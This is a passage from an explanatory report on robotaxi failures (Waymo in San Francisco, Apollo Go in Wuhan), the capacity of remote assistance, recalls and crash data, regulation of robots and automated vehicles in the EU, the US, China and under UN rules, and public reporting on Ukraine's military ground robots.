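The widely repeated figure of nearly 1,600 stops also comes from the filing. Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars spent some time in the blackout area and made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more. Waymo points out that ordinary traffic caused some of these. In over 96% of cases the car eventually drove on by itself, and in the rest, at most 63, someone had to fetch it. This matches the "at least 63" retrievals that SFCTA, the county's transport authority, gives in its summary of a public hearing in March 2026. SFCTA also writes that over 1,500 robotaxis stalled, but this mistakes the number of stops for the number of cars. An investigation by the magazine Fast Company, summarised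 by the Ukrainian technology site GSMinfo, took similar figures from public hearings.

During the stoppage, Waymo cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, one of them at the substation, according to SFCTA. The Voice of San Francisco reports from the hearing that city staff called Waymo's hotline for emergency services 31 times and once spent 53 minutes on hold. Waymo knew of two cars that emergency workers had moved themselves, but the head of the city's emergency department said her colleagues had moved many. Waymo's count may be too low, since a firefighter who moves a car has no particular reason to tell the company.

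The city could not order the fleet to stop, because the state regulates robotaxis, and a message to an executive is a poor substitute for an emergency stop. GSMinfo says that Mayor Daniel Lurie wrote to Waymo's co-chief executive to demand a suspension, and that the company then complied. Waymo's filing attributes the decision to street conditions and doesn't mention the mayor, though both accounts may be true.

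### Wuhan: cars that lost contact

On the evening of 31 March 2026, people in Wuhan began calling the traffic police about driverless cars stopped in the middle of the road. The cars belonged to Apollo Go, the robotaxi service of the Chinese internet company Baidu. ifeng's *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026), a commentary published 100 days later, puts their number at 80 to 100, on ring roads and other main routes. Several drivers failed to stop in time and hit vehicles from behind. One passenger was stuck on an elevated road for almost two hours. The car's SOS button and on-screen phone brought no effective help, and the traffic police eventually had to get the passenger out.

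According to the commentary, the cars had lost contact with Baidu's cloud platform, which triggered a rule telling them to stop where they were. The commentary cites no source for this cause and is not an investigator's report. The explanation is plausible, because losing a shared connection would account for so many cars stopping on the same evening, but it is less certain than Waymo's account of its own system.

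Apollo Go suspended its Wuhan service on 1 April, and on 9 July most of the cars were still under covers in remote car parks. Two weeks later, San Vicente (2026) reported in *La Chine autorise de nouveau la circulation des robotaxis* that robotaxi permits were in force again in China after several months of suspension. The article doesn't establish whether Apollo Go's cars had returned to Wuhan's roads. Its promotional text describes about a hundred vehicles "out of control", which is misleading if the cars had stopped as Baidu had programmed them to.

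### Stopping one car and stopping a hundred

A rule to stop in place makes some sense for a single car. If its modem fails on a city street, it blocks one lane, other traffic goes around it, and a crew can fetch it. But when a shared failure such as a cloud outage stops many cars at once, they block each other and the crews. Stanford CIS, a research centre on technology and law, noticed in images from San Francisco that some robotaxis were blocking others. Staff may have to move certain cars first to clear such a jam, which is difficult if the remote-assistance system treats each car separately.

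Missy Cummings, a professor at George Mason University, puts the average time needed to resolve a Waymo disruption at about 20 minutes, according to GSMinfo. Suppose that 100 cars need a crew for that long and the operator has ten crews. Clearing them all takes

100 × 20 / 10 = 200 minutes,

or more than three hours, even if the crews lose no time in traffic.

The cars therefore need a way to reach a minimal risk condition without remote staff. The self-driving truck company Aurora (2026) says that if no assistant answers, its trucks carry out a safe manoeuvre such as pulling off the freeway. This is a description of the design, not a test result. Stopping safely may also be harder for a robotaxi, which could find every space at the kerb occupied, or have to drive to the next exit if an elevated road has no hard shoulder. A draft Chinese standard, covered in the next section, would require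 vehicles to manage without their remote connection.

In San Francisco, the cars could still send requests but the answers came late, so a rule for lost connections would not have been enough. Each request also needs a time limit. If an answer doesn't arrive within, say, 30 seconds, the car could turn off the road or pull over while it still has room.

### Why the queue grew so suddenly

Waymo's cars coped for about five hours before the delays began. A simple queueing model shows how this can happen. Suppose 20 assistants serve a district and each takes half a minute to answer a request, so together they can answer 40 a minute. During a blackout, each car drives for five minutes after an answer before it sends another request. With no waiting, each car sends a request every 5.5 minutes, so N cars send N/5.5 requests a minute.

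The staff can keep up with 40 × 5.5 = 220 cars. Beyond that number, the average wait in minutes is

W = N/40 − 5.5.

| Cars in the district | Requests per minute if nobody waits | Average wait | Cars waiting for an assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 18 | Almost none | Almost none |
| 300 | 55 | 2 minutes | 80 |
| 600 | 109 | 9.5 minutes | 380 |

Every car above 220 in effect adds one more stopped car to the streets. The company would have little warning, because the wait for help stays close to zero until the number of cars nears that limit. The real situation is probably worse, since waiting cars also hold up cars that don't need help.

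Doubling the staff to 40 raises the limit to 440 cars, but reducing requests raises it more. If each car needs help only once in 25 minutes of driving, the original 20 assistants can serve 40 × 25.5 = 1,020 cars.

Waymo has mainly chosen to reduce the number of requests its cars send to remote assistants. It can now mark a region as blacked out, so its cars need fewer confirmations. It also added an internal alert for sudden surges in requests about dark traffic signals. At the March hearing, Waymo's Chinmay Jain said that in a regional outage the cars would not need to contact an assistant about dark signals at all, according to Wang (2026), in *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*.

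This remedy is sensible, but it removes a human check when the streets are unusually disorderly. It also creates a new message that changes how every car in a region behaves, and Waymo has to protect that message from intruders as carefully as it protects a software update.

### Who answers the cars?

In February 2026, Waymo had about 70 remote assistants on duty at any time for its 3,000 cars, according to its *Advice, not control* (2026). That is about one assistant for every 43 cars. The fleet has grown by about half since then, so the ratio may have changed.

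Outsiders can't use these numbers to calculate Waymo's limit, because they don't know how often its cars request remote help. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report from Senator Edward Markey's office, says he asked seven companies for this figure and all seven refused to give it. Markey is a critic of the industry, but most of the report's figures come from the companies.

About half of Waymo's remote assistants work in Arizona and Michigan and the rest in the Philippines, according to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026). Those in the Philippines need a local driving licence but not an American one. No other company in Senator Markey's inquiry uses staff abroad.

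Most of these assistants can only give advice. According to The Star's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026), only a US team that handles crashes and other incidents can move a stopped vehicle.

Tesla gives its remote staff more power, letting them drive a car at up to 10 mph (16 km/h), which is teleoperation. An employee could move a car out of a blocked junction without waiting for a crew. The low speed limit reduces the harm an intruder on that channel could do, as long as the car itself enforces it. Aurora says its trucks have no remote-driving function, so neither its staff nor an outsider could use one.

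Markey's report also compares the delay on the link between vehicles and staff.

| Company | Average one-way delay | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
| May Mobility | 100 to 140 milliseconds | 500 milliseconds |
| Waymo, staff in the US | 150 milliseconds | Not in the report |
| Waymo, staff abroad | 250 milliseconds | Not in the report |
| Nuro | 200 milliseconds | Not in the report |
| Motional | 300 from the vehicle, 80 to it | Not in the report |
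| Zoox | Not in the report | 333 milliseconds |
| Tesla and Aurora | Not provided | Not provided |

Waymo's longer signal delay to the Philippines seems a less serious risk than the report claims when a car is already stopped at a junction. The cars in San Francisco were waiting for a free assistant rather than being held up by signal delay, and a two-minute queue is 480 times as long as a 250-millisecond delay.

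The delay matters much more when someone is driving remotely. The report cites research suggesting that a 300-millisecond delay can make remote driving dangerous. At 10 mph, a car travels about 1.3 metres in that time. Of the companies in the inquiry, Tesla most needs to publish its delays, but it has disclosed none.

### When the remote answer is wrong

The companies assured Markey that their software would ignore dangerous advice. His report cites a case that casts doubt on this. The National Transportation Safety Board, the federal accident investigator, found that a Waymo car relied on incorrect information from a remote assistant and illegally passed a school bus that had its stop sign extended.

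The car's software can reject some bad advice, such as when a remote assistant marks a lane as clear but the lidar detects a wall there. But the software usually asks for help because it can't interpret the scene, so it often has no good way to check the reply and the assistant's judgement is the only safeguard.

The report raises the questions of whether this assistant had an American driving licence and whether a slow connection had delivered an outdated picture, but answers neither. The licence could matter because traffic rules differ between countries. However, the case is not evidence against using overseas staff unless investigators establish where the assistant was.

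Remote advice is only part of Waymo's problem with school buses. The company recalled about 3,000 cars in December 2025 after several had passed stopped buses. In November 2026, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the fix had worked, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*. Most of the violations NHTSA is examining happened after Waymo said it had installed the fix.

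### Closed freeway lanes

Remote assistance gives even less protection when the car's software doesn't detect a problem, because nothing then prompts the car to request help. This appears to partly explain Waymo's trouble with freeway roadworks. The June 2026 recall notice said that cars might fail to recognise a construction zone, or might enter one because the software prioritised avoiding another hazard. CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones* reports six such cars in Phoenix and seven near San Francisco in April and May. One passenger said that his car sped up as it passed through the roadworks and that police chased it.

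Waymo stopped its freeway rides in May, changed the software, and gradually resumed them starting in late July. On 5 November, three of its cars entered a closed construction area on Route 101 near Burlingame. The next day, another tried to get around highway patrol cars that were slowing traffic on Interstate 280.

On 11 November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo from running driverless cars on the state's freeways, calling the cars an "imminent hazard". It made the order public on 17 November, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*. The order stays in force until Waymo shows it has corrected the problem. Waymo also restricted freeway driving in other states, according to *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (Kelety, 2026). Its service continues on ordinary streets,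 and it still tests on freeways with a specialist behind the wheel.

The problem went beyond the two incidents the DMV described. Waymo filed two recalls on 19 November, each covering 4,488 vehicles, apparently its whole fleet. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that the first recall lists eight cases of cars in closed freeway lanes between 1 October and 6 November, and three more on 9 November. Waymo says none of them led to a collision or injury. As of 30 November, it had no permanent remedy, so it was temporarily keeping its driverless cars off freeways.

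The second recall concerns how cars respond to police officers directing traffic by hand. It followed a collision in which a car obeyed an officer until something briefly hid the officer from view. Waymo finished installing the fix on 6 November, before it filed the recall.

The freeway order shows that a regulator and an operator can withdraw one risky function from a whole fleet without stopping every car, which is an advantage over human drivers. But the DMV acted only after an earlier correction had failed, and by then Waymo's cars had repeatedly driven into areas where people might be working.

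### Are robotaxis still safer than human drivers?

Waymo's strongest defence is its crash record. *What California regulators want from Waymo* (Nusca, 2026) reports the company's figures for more than 270 million driverless miles up to June 2026. Compared with human drivers in similar conditions, its cars had 82% fewer crashes that caused an injury, 95% fewer that caused a serious injury or death, and 93% fewer that injured pedestrians. Waymo says the data covers Atlanta, Austin, Los Angeles, Phoenix and San Francisco.

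The company calculated these figures itself, and they depend on which human drivers it chose for the comparison. But a moderately unfair comparison would not explain all of an 82% reduction. The evidence on deaths is much weaker. American drivers average a little over one road death per 100 million miles, so we would expect only about three deaths in 270 million miles of human driving. A total for all roads also can't show whether the cars are safe in freeway roadworks.

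The Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026) offers some outside support. Its analysis of federal data found that Waymo's crash rate per million miles is falling, although accidents involving its cars in Los Angeles tripled last year. The rate can fall while accidents rise if the cars' mileage grows faster than the number of accidents. For example, if the cars drove four times as many miles and had three times as many accidents, the rate would fall by a quarter.

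Streetsblog NYC's *Waymo Is Not In The 'Vision Zero' Toolbox* (2026) argues that cities with Waymo cars have not become safer. It reports that traffic injuries in San Francisco rose by 2.6% between 2023 and 2025, but the counts it gives rose from 2,896 to 2,907, an increase of 0.4%.

Citywide totals are also a poor test of a small fleet. Suppose Waymo's cars replaced 3% of the city's driving and caused 82% fewer injuries. The city would then have about

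2,896 × 0.03 × 0.82 ≈ 71

fewer injuries a year. The difference between two yearly totals of this size typically varies by about √(2,896 + 2,907) ≈ 76 through chance alone, so the improvement could easily be invisible. The objection does count against any claim that robotaxis have already made a whole city safer.

Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, told Nusca that people expect such cars to be far safer than human drivers. He thinks companies would earn more trust if they were open about the technology's limits.

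The crash figures also leave out the harm that stopped robotaxis can cause, as San Francisco experienced. If a robotaxi holds up an ambulance for 40 minutes and the patient gets worse, the crash data won't show it. Regulators would need to publish the number and length of stops as well. Waymo at first claimed that its stoppage data was confidential. It later released the figures for 20 December but reserved the right to keep those in its regular quarterly reports secret.

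## What does the law require of civilian robots and vehicles?

In most large car markets outside the United States, a carmaker needs official approval before it can sell a new model. A maker of humanoid robots can usually declare for itself that its product meets the rules.

The European Union has gone furthest in writing rules for robots. Three EU laws apply, for example, to a humanoid sold there that carries boxes in warehouses, runs on a VLA, depends on its maker's cloud service and receives over-the-air updates.

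| Law | What it governs in the humanoid | When it applies |
|---|---|---|
| Machinery Regulation | Physical safety, including attacks that make the robot dangerous | 20 January 2027 |
| Cyber Resilience Act | Security of the robot, its software and the cloud functions it needs | Reporting since 11 September 2026, main duties from 11 December 2027 |
| AI Act, as amended in 2026 | AI with a safety role, through requirements to be added to the Machinery Regulation | By 2 August 2028 |

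### Design before sale

The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), known as the Machinery Regulation, covers powered assemblies of linked parts, at least one of which moves. The maker must assess the risks and meet a list of essential safety requirements, one of which is that the control system must withstand foreseeable malicious attempts to create a hazard. A humanoid that gives strangers on its network root access to its motors, as the G1 EDU did, would be hard to reconcile with that requirement.

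Makers normally show compliance by following harmonised standards, which are standards the EU formally recognises for this purpose. Until those exist, makers must base their risk assessments on current technical standards, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2026).

The same humanoid might come under different rules if its maker sold it for housework. The Regulation does not cover household appliances for domestic use that fall under the EU's laws on radio or low-voltage equipment. A robot vacuum is clearly such an appliance, and a humanoid that folds laundry may be one too. The Regulation also does not cover machines specially designed for the military or the police.

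The Cyber Resilience Act applies in both homes and warehouses. From December 2027, a maker may sell a connected product only if it has no known exploitable flaws and ships with secure default settings. The Act also covers a maker's cloud functions if the product needs them to work. Unitree's failure to check who owned a robot would therefore count as a flaw in the product, even though the faulty code ran on a server.

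The AI Act originally applied to machinery directly. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) moved machinery to a list of products to which only a few of the Act's articles apply. The European Commission must now write matching requirements into the Machinery Regulation. According to EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230*, a maker will then, in principle, need only one conformity assessment for its machine. This is a reasonable simplification. However, from January 2027 until as late as August 2028, the humanoid's maker will have general safety duties but none of the AI Act's specific ones, such as those on training data and human oversight.

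UN Regulation 155 requires carmakers to manage cyber risks from a car's design to the end of its life. Its list of threats includes attacks through the carmaker's servers, which the ISO/SAE 21434 standard leaves out. The EU has applied the regulation to all new cars since July 2024.

The rules on how well a car must drive itself are separate from Regulation 155. A UN forum adopted them on 24 June 2026, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). They require the maker to run a safety management system and present a safety case showing that the car poses no unreasonable risk.

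The forum adopted two versions. UN Regulation 185 is for countries that approve vehicles before sale, and a parallel technical regulation can also serve countries where makers certify their own cars. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reported that the rules were expected to take effect in about a month. That looks too early for Regulation 185, which is more likely to take effect in early 2027 because the underlying treaty normally gives countries six months to object.

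China's first mandatory standard for automated driving, GB 44721-2026, takes effect on 1 July 2027. It covers passenger and goods vehicles at Level 3, where a person must take over when prompted, and Level 4, where the vehicle drives itself without human help within its permitted conditions. Internet Info Agency's *China Issues First Mandatory National Standard for L3/L4 Autonomous Driving Systems* (2026) reports that these vehicles must be at least as safe as a competent, attentive human driver. The UN rules use a similar benchmark.

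That benchmark could apply to a car's average performance or to its performance in each kind of situation. According to Waymo's own figures, its cars do better than people on average. But they repeatedly entered closed construction zones, which a competent driver would rarely do. A regulator that looks only at averages could approve a car that fails badly in one kind of situation.

### Who checks before sale?

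Under the UN regulations, a government approval authority examines the evidence before the carmaker can sell the vehicle. China's standard combines an assessment of the company, a review of its safety documents, and tests by an independent organisation on tracks, on roads and in simulation.

In the United States, carmakers certify their own vehicles, and no federal standard sets how well driving software must perform. Some states partly fill this gap by requiring permits. California requires one from its Department of Motor Vehicles for driverless cars, and another from its Public Utilities Commission before a company can carry paying passengers. The UN's technical regulation doesn't bind American makers unless NHTSA adopts it into its own rules.

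Whether a humanoid robot in the EU needs outside assessment depends on an undefined phrase, "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour". The European Parliament's *Regulation on machinery products* lists six categories of machinery that an independent body must assess, including safety components that use machine learning and have this kind of behaviour. Makers can assess most other machines themselves.

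Cristal Standards (2025), a consultancy, points out that the Regulation doesn't define self-evolving behaviour. The phrase could mean only models that keep learning after sale, or it could include any model that learned during training, as most models in use did. If the humanoid uses a fixed, trained model to predict whether it can still stop without falling, then on the narrow reading nobody outside the company has to examine that model before sale.

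The AI Act's requirements may depend on the same phrase, because the Act normally treats AI in a product as high-risk only if the AI has a safety role and the product needs outside assessment. On the narrow reading, the humanoid could also fall outside the requirements due in 2028.

Under the 2026 amendment, safety components include those whose failure endangers people, so a VLA that swings a heavy box at head height surely qualifies. The maker could still argue that its VLA has no safety role, because the amendment excludes AI used only for convenience, automation or performance. The explanatory text stresses the provider's declared purpose, so makers and authorities will probably disagree about such cases.

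The Cyber Resilience Act requires stricter assessment for listed products such as firewalls and smart door locks. The lists don't name humanoid robots, so a maker may be able to sell one without an independent test of its security.

### Reporting flaws and incidents

Since September 2026, makers of connected products in the EU have had to report flaws that attackers are actively exploiting. They must send an early warning within 24 hours of learning of the exploitation, more detail within 72 hours, and a final report within 14 days of a fix becoming available. The duty covers products sold before the Act's main rules apply. Makers must also report severe security incidents.

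This would not have forced Unitree to report UniBLEed or SharkNinja to report its certificate flaw, as long as only researchers had used them. It is more likely to have covered the intrusions into Ecovacs vacuums, because strangers took control of the robots. The main duties, which start in December 2027, will matter more for flaws that researchers find first, because makers will need a process for receiving such reports and will have to fix flaws without delay. SharkNinja's four months would be much harder to defend under those duties.

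UN Regulation 155 requires carmakers to report on their security monitoring, including new attacks, at least once a year. The new UN rules on automated driving add requirements to monitor and report how the cars perform after sale, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for a new UN Global Technical Regulation* (2026).

The 2025 version of NHTSA's standing order requires companies to report serious crashes involving automated vehicles within five days. The order doesn't cover stoppages, so it doesn't apply to most of what went wrong during San Francisco's blackout.

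China has put more emphasis on preserving evidence. Another mandatory standard, GB 44497-2024, requires automated vehicles to record their operation. *Chinese Automated Driving Standards* (2026), an unofficial guide whose compiler used AI tools, describes September 2026 guidance from the Supreme People's Court. The guidance lets courts order carmakers and operators to hand over complete records when the records are needed to find the cause of a crash.

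### Updates in service

UN Regulation 156 requires a carmaker to protect its software updates from tampering and to check whether each one affects the vehicle's approval. If an update fails partway, the car must be able to restore the earlier version or enter a safe state. China's similar standard, GB 44496-2024, applies to vehicle types submitted for approval since 1 July 2026.

For robots, EU machinery law is weaker on updates. It treats a change as a "substantial modification" only if the manufacturer did not foresee or plan it. The change must also create a new hazard or increase a risk, and require new protective devices or measures to keep the machine stable or strong enough. A manufacturer that plans to replace its robot's VLA every month could argue that these updates never meet the definition, even if each one changes how the robot moves. The manufacturer would still be responsible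 for the robot's safety, but might not have to assess the whole machine again.

The Cyber Resilience Act will require makers to provide security updates for as long as they expect a product to be in use, with a minimum of five years unless the expected use is shorter. A warehouse might well keep a humanoid for more than five years, so a buyer should compare the promised support period with the robot's planned working life.

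### Remote operation

The June 2026 draft of China's driving standard required a car to choose a reasonable course of action by itself if communication became unreliable or remote assistance failed, according to the ifeng commentary on the Wuhan stoppage. TechNode reports that the final text covers remote assistance, and Internet Info Agency reports that it sets conditions for manoeuvres that bring a car to a low-risk state. Neither report shows whether the final text kept the June wording.

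Even if it did, the clause might not prevent a repeat of what happened in Wuhan. The cars there apparently did act by themselves, by stopping where they were. How much the clause helps depends on whether testers accept stopping in a traffic lane as reasonable, and whether they test what happens when a hundred cars do it at once.

Some Chinese cities also regulate staffing. Shanghai's rules for driverless test and demonstration cars, in force since 30 October 2026, normally require one remote safety officer per car, but an officer may supervise up to three with approval. At that ratio, Waymo's February fleet of 3,000 cars would need 1,000 people on duty, and Waymo had about 70. The comparison is rough because safety officers monitor the cars, whereas Waymo's assistants mostly respond when a car requests help.

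Shanghai also requires the operator to dispatch staff to an immobilised car within 15 minutes. That is realistic for a single breakdown, but a company with ten crews could hardly manage it if 100 cars stopped at once.

For robots, the Machinery Regulation allows a remote supervisor of an autonomous mobile machine only to start it, stop it or move it to a safe position. A machine that a person steers remotely must stop automatically if it loses the control signal. A humanoid's maker would have to ensure that the robot keeps its balance as it stops.

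### Powers to recall or suspend

NHTSA can order a recall when a defect creates an unreasonable risk, though manufacturers usually file recalls themselves. Recalls suit software faults that engineers can identify and correct, but they take too long to help when a fleet is blocking a fire station.

State permits allow a faster response, as California showed when it barred Waymo from freeways. Under California's Assembly Bill 1777, which took effect in July 2026, local emergency officials can also send an operator an electronic boundary, and the operator must direct its cars to leave or avoid that area within two minutes. If the law had been in effect during the San Francisco blackout, it would have given firefighters a formal way to keep cars away, but it would not have freed cars that were already stuck.

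A draft traffic law that China's legislature published in August 2026 would give national authorities explicit power to suspend or prohibit the use of a dangerous automated-driving system and to require recalls. The manufacturer or importer would be responsible for traffic violations committed while the system is driving, and would have to prove any claim that the system was not at fault.

In the EU, national market surveillance authorities can act against unsafe robots. The Machinery Regulation defines a recall as getting products back from users, and a withdrawal as keeping products still in the supply chain off the market. Neither measure can halt robots that are already working. In an emergency, the authorities would depend on the maker or the operator to stop the robots.

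| Product | Before sale or use | Afterwards | Where nobody has to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driverless car, EU | Approval authority | Approval and market surveillance authorities | How a city copes when a whole fleet stops |
| Driverless car, US | The maker, plus permit agencies in some states | NHTSA and those states | Driving software, in states without permits |
| Warehouse humanoid, EU | Usually the maker | Market surveillance authorities | Perhaps any AI model that no longer learns |
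| Home robot, US | The maker, plus approval of its radio | Consumer Product Safety Commission | Cybersecurity |

Delivery robots don't fit neatly into this scheme. Regulation 185 covers cars, buses, lorries and some light vehicles, according to GlobalAutoRegs (2026). UN expert groups have concluded that delivery robots and urban shuttles may need their own vehicle category, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Regulatory fitness for Automated Driving Systems* (2026). In the EU, machinery law can cover a delivery robot as a machine, but national or local rules determine whether it may use a particular pavement.

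### Restricting makers by country

The United States also restricts some products based on their origin. A Commerce Department rule of January 2025 bans certain communication and automated driving software in passenger vehicles from model year 2027 if it comes from companies with ties to China or Russia. The ban extends to these companies' communication hardware from model year 2030. The rule covers vehicles under 10,001 pounds (about 4.5 tonnes), so it would not apply to a full-size city bus like Oslo's Yutong.

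On 28 July 2026 the Federal Communications Commission, or FCC (2026), added foreign-produced "advanced robotic devices" to its Covered List. These are mobile robots such as humanoids and robot dogs. New models on the list generally can't get the radio approval that most electronic devices need before import or sale. The FCC was implementing a security decision by other federal agencies. It had already listed foreign-made drones in December 2025.

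Morgan Lewis' *FCC Adds Foreign-Produced Advanced Robotic Devices and Power Inverters to Covered List* (2026) explains that coverage depends on where and how a company makes the robot, not on who owns the company. A humanoid made in Germany or Japan is covered, just like one made in China. Morrison Foerster's *Foreign-Produced Technology in the Crosshairs* says that the test comes from the federal definition of a "domestic end product" and that mobile warehouse robots are probably covered. The law firm Pillsbury lists the exclusions, which include medical robots and fixed factory arms.

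The best argument for such restrictions is that a maker keeps access to its product after selling it. A government can pressure a company within its reach to use that access, and a product that passes a security test today could receive a harmful update next year. Wireless Estimator's *FCC adds foreign-made robots, power inverters to covered list* describes a robot dog that connected to a cloud tunnel based in China and was later found on the networks of several universities, including MIT and Princeton. The tunnel offered a route into those networks, but this doesn't show that a government used it.

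This argument supports restricting makers under an adversary's control, but it doesn't explain why the FCC's list includes a robot from an ally. The agencies' main reason for including it is the fear that dependence on foreign supplies could disrupt the economy, which is a separate problem from hacking.

Country restrictions also don't address weak security in the products they allow. The Jeep, Kia, Subaru and Shark flaws were all in products from makers that are neither Chinese nor Russian. Universal Robots' arms also had a severe flaw, and the FCC's list doesn't cover fixed arms.

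The FCC's approach could keep older, less secure robots on the market. Shops can still import and sell models the FCC has already approved, and owners can keep using them, but a new foreign model with better security can't get approval without an exemption. Under the earlier drone listing, even changes to an existing model are ineligible for approval if they require it, according to Mondaq's *In Unexpected, First-of-Its-Kind Action, FCC Adds All Foreign-Produced Uncrewed Aircraft Systems*. If the FCC treats robots the same way, a maker might be unable to replace an insecure radio module.

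The listing has exemptions. The Defense Department, which now calls itself the Department of War, can conditionally approve robots that it finds pose no unacceptable risk. In January 2026 it cleared certain foreign drones and parts, according to Mondaq's *FCC Updates Covered List Based on DoW National Security Determination*. The listing also does not restrict purchases by federal agencies. A defence bill that the House of Representatives passed in July would stop the Defense Department from buying humanoids from foreign adversaries, according to Cleary Gottlieb's *FCC Adds Foreign-Produced Robotics, Power Inverters to Covered List* (2026).

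SlashGear reports that DJI sued over the drone restrictions in February 2026, arguing that they unfairly limit its American business. The restrictions could be unfair whether or not DJI's access is dangerous. An independent tester could, however, check Yutong's denial of remote control and Unitree's claim of offline design, and regulators should give manufacturers a way to prove such claims.

Ruter took a more precise approach in Oslo by controlling the bus's connection and updates. This protects against a maker acting under pressure and against a criminal who breaks into the maker's servers, but only if the operator has the engineers to use that control and the maker hasn't hidden another connection. Excluding certain makers can still be sensible for a robot in a power station, where even a small chance of remote shutdown may be unacceptable.

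## What does public reporting show about military robots?

Military robots use much of the same technology as delivery robots and robotaxis, but they work where an enemy is trying to jam, capture or destroy them. News reports often call any such machine "autonomous", whether its software only steers around a ditch or chooses targets to attack. The table separates four levels of automation.

| Kind of machine | What a person decides | What the software decides | Example |
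|---|---|---|---|
| Remotely steered | Every movement and every shot | Only how to carry out each command | Ukrainian ground robot with a machine gun |
| Automated in navigation | The destination or route | How to get there | US Navy drone boats |
| Automated in the final approach | The target | How to keep following the target and hit it | Drones with the Ukrainian TFL-1 module |
| Able to select targets | The area, and perhaps the kinds of target | Which object to attack | Russian Molniya drone, according to Ukrainian officials |

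A model with more than one mode can belong in several rows. Most of the public evidence from combat comes from Ukraine, where both armies have an interest in what outsiders believe about their weapons.

### Ukraine's ground robots

Ukraine's ground robots are used mostly for transport. *Ukraine's Ground Robots and the Economics of Survival* (Bidochko, 2026) reports that in the 3rd Assault Brigade, roughly 95% of the robots' tasks involve supplies or evacuation and only 2% involve combat. Russian drones monitor the last few kilometres of road before the front, so a driver or a stretcher team may not survive the trip. Many robots are lost on the way too. CEPA, a think tank, describes the roads to the city of Kostyantynivka as littered with destroyed ground robots.

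Ukraine's defence ministry records ground-robot missions in DELTA, its battlefield-management system. Its figures, published in *Defence Forces complete over 100,000 missions using ground drones* (2026), rise from 7,511 missions in January to 19,969 in July, with another 15,729 in the first 20 days of August. UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine’s Ground Robots Just Passed 25,000 Missions a Month* reports more than 25,000 for all of August. The figures are consistent, because the rate for the first 20 days, about 786 missions a day, would give roughly 24,400 for the month.

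These figures all come from the Ukrainian side, and units have a reason to log as many missions as possible because completed missions earn them points to exchange for equipment. Bidochko notes that a separate system verifies the missions first, which limits exaggeration but doesn't make the count independent.

The number of robots in service is harder to establish. *UGVs have completed more than 66,300 missions since beginning of year* (2026) reports that the ministry has contracted more than 22,000 robots in 2026, nearly twice as many as in all of 2025. Some of these may not have been delivered yet, and many new robots only replace lost ones. The head of Tencore, a robot manufacturer, said in late 2025 that one brigade had reported losing two to five a day. At that rate a brigade would need 730 to 1,825 replacements a year, and a dozen brigades at the top of that range would need about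 as many robots as the ministry has contracted.

Counts of Russian robots are even less reliable. *Ukraine says it hit over 4,000 Russian ground robots in 2026* (Vivdych, 2026) also gives a Ukrainian General Staff tally of only 3,213 since 2022, as of 23 November. A total for almost five years can't be smaller than the total for 2026 alone if both count the same thing. One count may include damaged robots or several hits on the same robot, but neither measures the size of Russia's fleet. Bidochko cites 32 documented Russian models, at least 20 of them with confirmed combat use. This shows that Russia has a real programme, though some models may exist only in small numbers.

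Claims about what the robots achieve need the same care, because some are forecasts. The Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, reports that Brigadier General Andriy Biletskyi, who commands Ukraine's 3rd Army Corps, has argued that units using robots intensively could need up to 30% fewer front-line infantry by the end of 2026 and eventually up to 80% fewer. A 2024 model by the Ukrainian General Staff also forecast a possible 30% reduction, but in losses rather than in the number of soldiers needed. The brigades' own delivery records are more concrete. The 3rd Assault Brigade says its robots carried 30 tons a month in January 2025 and 300 a year later.

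### Robots with guns

The longest reported mission by an armed ground robot lasted 45 days. The Atlantic Council's *Ukraine's robot army will be crucial in 2026* reports that Ukrainian officers said they held a front-line position in late 2025 with one remote-controlled robot armed with a machine gun. Mykola Zinkevych of the Third Army Corps said that no soldiers were at the position. But the robot needed maintenance and ammunition every 48 hours, or about 22 times, so it depended on people who could reach it or bring it back. The claim also comes from the force that ran the mission, and the mission's length shows little about the robot's effectiveness unless we know how often Russian troops attacked.

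In July 2026 a Ukrainian drone boat landed a ground robot on the Russian-held Kinburn Spit, on the Black Sea coast, where it fired on targets. The 123rd Brigade, which ran the mission, believes it was the first of its kind. The robot had a machine gun and an "AI-assisted" targeting system. Bidochko doesn't explain what the system did, and the phrase could mean anything from highlighting a figure on the operator's screen to aiming the gun.

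Ukraine also said in April 2026 that robots had captured a Russian position. RAND's *Robots Just Captured a Russian Position in Ukraine* (2026) advises against worrying about real-life Terminators yet. This is sensible advice, because soldiers can steer every robot in an assault from a distance.

Other armed robots have narrower jobs. CEPA reports that some shoot at Russian drones that lie in wait beside supply routes. The Modern War Institute at the US Military Academy reports that others carry explosives into Russian positions and blow themselves up. These exploding robots need only a route and a trigger, so they could work with very little software.

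### What happens when the link fails?

A remotely steered robot depends on its video link. Many early Ukrainian models had a control range of 2 to 5 km, but supply routes through the danger zone are now as long as 15 to 20 km. At 15 km/h, a typical top speed, a 20 km route takes 80 minutes each way, and real trips can be much slower. Near Pokrovsk in March 2026, a robot took 12 hours to bring back a wounded soldier, travelling about 12 km each way at an average of 2 km/h. A drone hit the robot and it briefly lost contact, but the soldier survived.

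Crews switch between radio, fibre-optic cable, relay aircraft and the Starlink satellite network. Since mid-2026 Russia has used dedicated jammers against the frequencies that Starlink terminals need. Bidochko says that even without jamming, Starlink often can't carry continuous video from an armed ground robot.

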